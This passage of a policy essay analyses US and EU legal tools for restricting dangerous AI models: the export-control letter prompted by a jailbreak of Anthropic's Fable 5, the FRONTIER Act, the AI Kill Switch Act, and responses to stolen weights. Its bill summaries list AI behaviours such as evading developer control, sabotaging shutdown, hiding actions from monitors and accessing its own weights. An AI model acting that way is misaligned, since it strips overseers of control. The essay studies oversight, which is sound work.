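It did not name its legal basis either. Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* both identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the probable basis. Under that Act, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect at once. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter that later ended the restrictions supports this reading. In the passage quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce wrote that a licence was no longer needed for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. The President did not have to declare an emergency for any of this.

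Export law covers weights more clearly than it covers access to a running model. Weights are a file, and sending a file abroad is an export. Fable's users received only replies, not the file. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the rules also don't treat technology as released merely because someone could access it. Commerce might therefore have had a stronger case for an order limited to the weights, but that order would have affected few people except Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem.

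On 26 June Commerce let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In its letter, Commerce said it had revised its estimate of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, Cyber Security News (2026) reported. Anthropic had promised to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it released future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

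Anthropic had also blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute. Officials had first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible, but the officials settled for much less. Perhaps the danger was smaller than they had believed, or perhaps they mainly wanted the promises.

Critics objected to both the evidence and the procedure. CEPA, a think tank, complained that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. "Cleared" may be too strong, since Anthropic claimed only that the government had helped test the safeguards. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the legal basis, and a legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that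 the shutdown had not improved safety at all. That is hard to judge without the government's evidence, but the objection to the procedure is convincing whatever the jailbreak could do, because Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no hearing at which to argue its case.

The order showed how quickly a government can act while a developer controls the weights. If an intruder had copied Fable's weights on 11 June, the same order would have cut off Anthropic's customers, including people who used the model to defend networks, but left the intruder's copy running.

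### The June executive order and what came after it

Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a milder approach. *License to model* (2026), a note from the law firm HSF Kramer, describes President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Agencies are to design classified tests that identify which models need review, and to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can share information about cyber threats.

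The review is voluntary, but after 12 June every developer knew that refusing a request could bring export controls. At the end of June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations, and OpenAI agreed, although it had not planned a limit. For stolen weights, the clearinghouse is the more useful part of the order because it would give officials a place to send a warning, if infrastructure operators join.

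Later federal action dealt with chips more than with weights. On 16 November, according to Lau and colleagues' roundup for that month, Commerce issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Neither step required the government to declare a new national emergency. No standing rule requires a licence to export weights. The Biden administration had written one, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

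### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would replace improvised letters with a fixed procedure. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

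- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- the model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt or that weights have spread. Section 8 is therefore closest to a capability trigger, but it also requires the danger to be near.

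An order comes in two stages. For a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and can skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger is too close. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and the Secretary must issue it while the provisional order is still in force. If the bill had become law and the Secretary acted the day after the imagined company reported its theft, the latest possible dates would be these:

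| Step | Limit in the bill | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves a provisional order | None | 3 June |
| Company asks for a hearing | 10 days after service | 13 June |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request | 13 July |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after service, or 7 days after the decision if that is sooner | 18 July |
| Final order lapses unless renewed | 90 days after issue | 16 October |

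The Secretary can renew a final order as often as necessary, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. The Secretary must also lift an order once the company has met its conditions. These limits are much tighter than those on a national emergency, which presidents can keep renewing for decades by issuing a notice.

At the hearing, which the Secretary's own department runs, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. No court can review a provisional order until a final one has followed, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. An official could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge ever examining the evidence. After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in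 force during the suit unless the court suspends it.

Congress would receive every order within three days, but the Secretary would be required to publish only final orders. For the first six weeks, the public might know as little about an order as it did about the June letter.

Section 8 would also be the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill's text applies this limit to the President too. It would make a letter like the one of 12 June unenforceable if the letter rested on such a risk. Commerce might answer that its concern was foreign access rather than catastrophe and continue to use export controls. A court would then have to decide what the real ground was. The clause protects developers but not people who steal weights, so a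 President who declared an emergency under IEEPA could still freeze a foreign thief's assets.

### Whom an emergency order would bind

Section 8 could stop an open release before it happens. The bill counts making a model available for others to copy as deployment, so the Secretary could forbid a developer to publish its weights. The order could forbid only publication and let customers keep supervised access. Blocking a release is Section 8's most valuable use against proliferation, because officials can act while the developer still has the only copies. But they would have to learn of the plan in time, and the bill does not require advance notice.

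An order achieves much less after a theft because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A thief who works alone isn't acting together with the company he robbed, so the order doesn't bind him. The order also covers altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, and later models trained largely on its outputs, but that doesn't extend it to more people. In the example, the final order would still be in force on 20 September, but it would not prohibit the thief from attacking the hospitals, which other laws already forbid.

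The robbed company is not an obvious target for an order either. The Secretary has to find that the company's own development, deployment or use of the model presents the risk, and a theft does not make its supervised service more dangerous. The bill mentions "storage" in its definition of catastrophic risk but not in its list of activities that an order can suspend. If a company kept a dangerous model on badly guarded servers and didn't use it, the Secretary might have no activity to restrict. If the model was in use, the Secretary could suspend that use until the company had repaired its security. That would be a sensible order on 3 June if the intruder might return for the next model.

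The definition also requires that the help with weapons be "not publicly available." Once somebody has posted stolen weights, a company's lawyers could argue that the model's help is now public, so the company's own service no longer meets this condition. The argument may fail, because another clause suggests that information available only from an AI model does not count as public. Congress could prevent the dispute by saying so directly.

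An American company that fine-tuned a leaked copy might become a frontier developer under the bill, which counts the computation used in the original training as well as in any later modification. The company could arguably cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after a day of fine-tuning, and the Secretary could then also issue an order against it. Such orders would help against known businesses in the United States, but not against an unknown person or a foreign intelligence service.

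### The AI Kill Switch Act and recall in Europe

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off users or shut it down, but only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents are defined by the model's behaviour, and include sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, and causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend. A model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights also counts, but a person stealing the weights or a company publishing them does not.

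Even after an incident, the Secretary can give orders only to large companies that offer the model as a service. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the Secretary considers the request. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no date for an order to lapse. The bill requires the company to preserve the weights and its usage data, which could later help investigators compare a posted copy with the original.

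The European Union's AI Act formally goes further. Under Article 93, the European Commission can, without declaring an emergency, request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can do this with a model it hosts, but not with copies of weights that have already spread.

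### How prepared the government is

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three AI threats, including a foreign actor stealing the weights of a powerful model. They recommended borrowing from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come, and writing response plans for plausible cases in advance.

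An executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. By December 2026 the government had gained some technical skill, as the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed, and it had the voluntary review. But it no longer had the reporting requirement, which would have let officials know before a theft which companies held large models and how well they guarded them.

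A proposal published in War on the Rocks would create a permanent agency to review the security of AI models. The agency would have its own emergency powers and would replace "blunt tools" such as the June export controls. In November, some House members formed an AI caucus to assess incidents quickly and inform Congress. Neither is a plan for the first days after a theft. Such a plan would use seven kinds of measures.

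| Measure | What it can still prevent | How fast | Authority | Need for a newly declared emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings to infrastructure operators | Surprise, and delay in repairs | Hours or days | Ordinary powers of the FBI and Homeland Security | No |
| Urgent patching | Attacks through flaws that defenders can find | Weeks or months | Binding directives to federal agencies and some industries; otherwise persuasion | No |
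| Takedowns | Casual downloads, and sometimes a complete copy | Hours or days | Owners' notices and court orders | No |
| Checks on computing customers | Use by people without their own processors | Days if companies agree, months for a rule | Company policy, export rules or IEEPA | No |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Turning a model's advice into a pathogen | Months to close the gaps | Conditions on federal money; a general duty needs a statute | No |
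| Sanctions | Purchases by a known foreign thief, and perhaps the next theft | Weeks or longer | IEEPA or the Entity List | Only if existing emergencies don't fit |
| Diplomacy | Further sharing, or a release not yet made | Days to months | The President's ordinary powers | No |

### After a theft

Repairs matter most because they work no matter who has the weights, even if investigators never find the thief. On the earlier timetable of 60 days to produce a fix and 60 more to install it, work that starts on 2 June finishes on 30 September, ten days after the attack. If the hospitals have to install the fix in 30 days, they finish on 31 August, 20 days before the attack.

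Federal law is weakest at the step of getting security flaws fixed. The Department of Homeland Security can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw within days. After criminals shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration used its ordinary powers to issue binding security orders to pipeline companies. No official appears to have a similar power to make private hospitals install a fix. Declaring a national emergency would not obviously create one, since the International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with foreign property.

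Money is another limit. A 2021 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" when a serious cyber incident has happened or will probably happen soon, and the declaration opens a fund for the response. Of the existing powers, this one comes closest to a proliferation trigger, because it can be used before harm occurs and lasts for up to 120 days at a time. But Congress authorised only $20 million a year for the fund. Split among the roughly 6,000 American hospitals, that would be about $3,300 each, enough to pay a technician for a few days.

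A thief without processors has to rent them, so checks on computing customers could help catch him, but he needs so few that a check on only the largest customers would miss him. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and each processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, as one common type does. Eight processors can then hold the model. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for each processor, they would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. Thousands of ordinary businesses spend that much. Checking the largest customers would work better against somebody who wanted to retrain the model heavily or attack many targets at once. It would not catch a state with its own data centres, which has no need to rent.

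Cloud companies can check their customers' identities without being told to, and the government could ask them on the day of the theft to look for a particular suspect. A compulsory rule takes longer. President Trump ordered one for foreign customers in January 2021, using the emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The Commerce Department proposed the details in January 2024 and had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. A lack of emergency powers did not cause the delay, since the emergency was in effect throughout.

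The same 2015 emergency may be enough for sanctions. It covers foreigners who use computers to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage or private gain, so it fits a criminal group or a rival company. A spy agency that wanted the model for military use might fall outside that part of the order. The government also can't impose sanctions until investigators identify the thief. Sanctions can then stop the thief from buying American chips or cloud services, and they may discourage the next theft, but they don't make the thief delete the weights.

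Diplomacy may be slightly more likely to work after a state steals the weights than after any other kind of loss. A government that has the only stolen copy of a dangerous model also has reasons to keep it from criminals. The victim could privately press that government to guard the copy, or threaten retaliation for an attack, but nobody could verify a promise to delete it.

Screening DNA orders becomes important if the model's dangerous skill is biological, though it would do nothing about the attack on the hospitals. Following the model's advice may require genetic material that the thief has to buy, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that do this, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of the policy.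 A thief without federal funding can still look for a seller that doesn't screen. Closing that gap would probably take a statute, which Congress should pass before a theft.

### After a leak or a foreign open release

Takedowns failed to contain LLaMA, but they might work better on the first day of a leak if the model is much larger. With BitTorrent, no downloader can have a complete file until the uploader has sent out every piece at least once. For a terabyte, that takes about 22 hours at 100 million bits per second. If the uploader's internet provider cuts the connection before then, the downloaders together have only part of the file. At a billion bits per second, the upload takes a little over two hours.

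There is a small chance of stopping an upload before a complete copy gets out. The developer has to notice the posting, show that it is genuine and find the uploader, who may be hiding behind several other computers. A court can order a provider to act without a declared emergency, but the upload may finish before a judge rules. The developer and the main internet companies could agree in advance on whom to call and what proof to accept. Once a complete copy is out, repairs and warnings matter more than takedowns.

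Before a foreign open release, the government can run tests, issue warnings and make requests, the same options it had with Kimi K3. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes companies in foreign commerce, so on paper a Chinese publisher might be subject to an order. But the penalties of up to $10 million a day would matter only to a company with money or staff within reach of American courts.

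Blocking Americans from downloading the weights would raise another legal problem. IEEPA does not let the President regulate the import of "informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled, but American users would argue that they do.

### Whether a declaration adds anything

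Almost none of these measures needs a newly declared emergency. Critics could object that a declaration without a useful response is only a signal, but supporters could reply that signals can be useful. British hospitals ignored two ordinary notices to install the fix that would have stopped WannaCry, and a President's declaration might have got their managers' attention.

The reply has some force, because a signal can have little downside. If a declaration had a downside of 1 unit, against the loss of 1,000 assumed in the earlier worked example, it would only have to lower the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. But an ordinary warning could name the same flaws and the same deadline, so the declaration is worth making only if it lowers the risk by that much more than the warning would. There is little evidence on whether it does. The effect would probably also weaken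 with use, since dozens of national emergencies are already in force in the United States and few Americans are aware of most of them.

A public warning can also do harm. The thief learns from it that the company has noticed, and may use the model sooner or sell it before investigators arrive. Others learn that a copy exists and may be worth finding. These risks hardly matter after a public leak, because the copy is already public. If the theft was silent, a private warning to hospitals and software makers may get most of the repairs done while avoiding them.

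A declaration would be easier to justify if Congress had already attached measures to it, such as money for repairs or a duty on hospitals to install a named fix within 30 days. Congress could make both depend on a finding that the weights of a listed model have spread, and let them expire when the repairs are done. Without such a law, a President who declared an emergency on 3 June could freeze foreign assets once he had identified their owners, but the declaration would give hospital technicians nothing beyond the list of fixes that Homeland Security could have sent them the day before.
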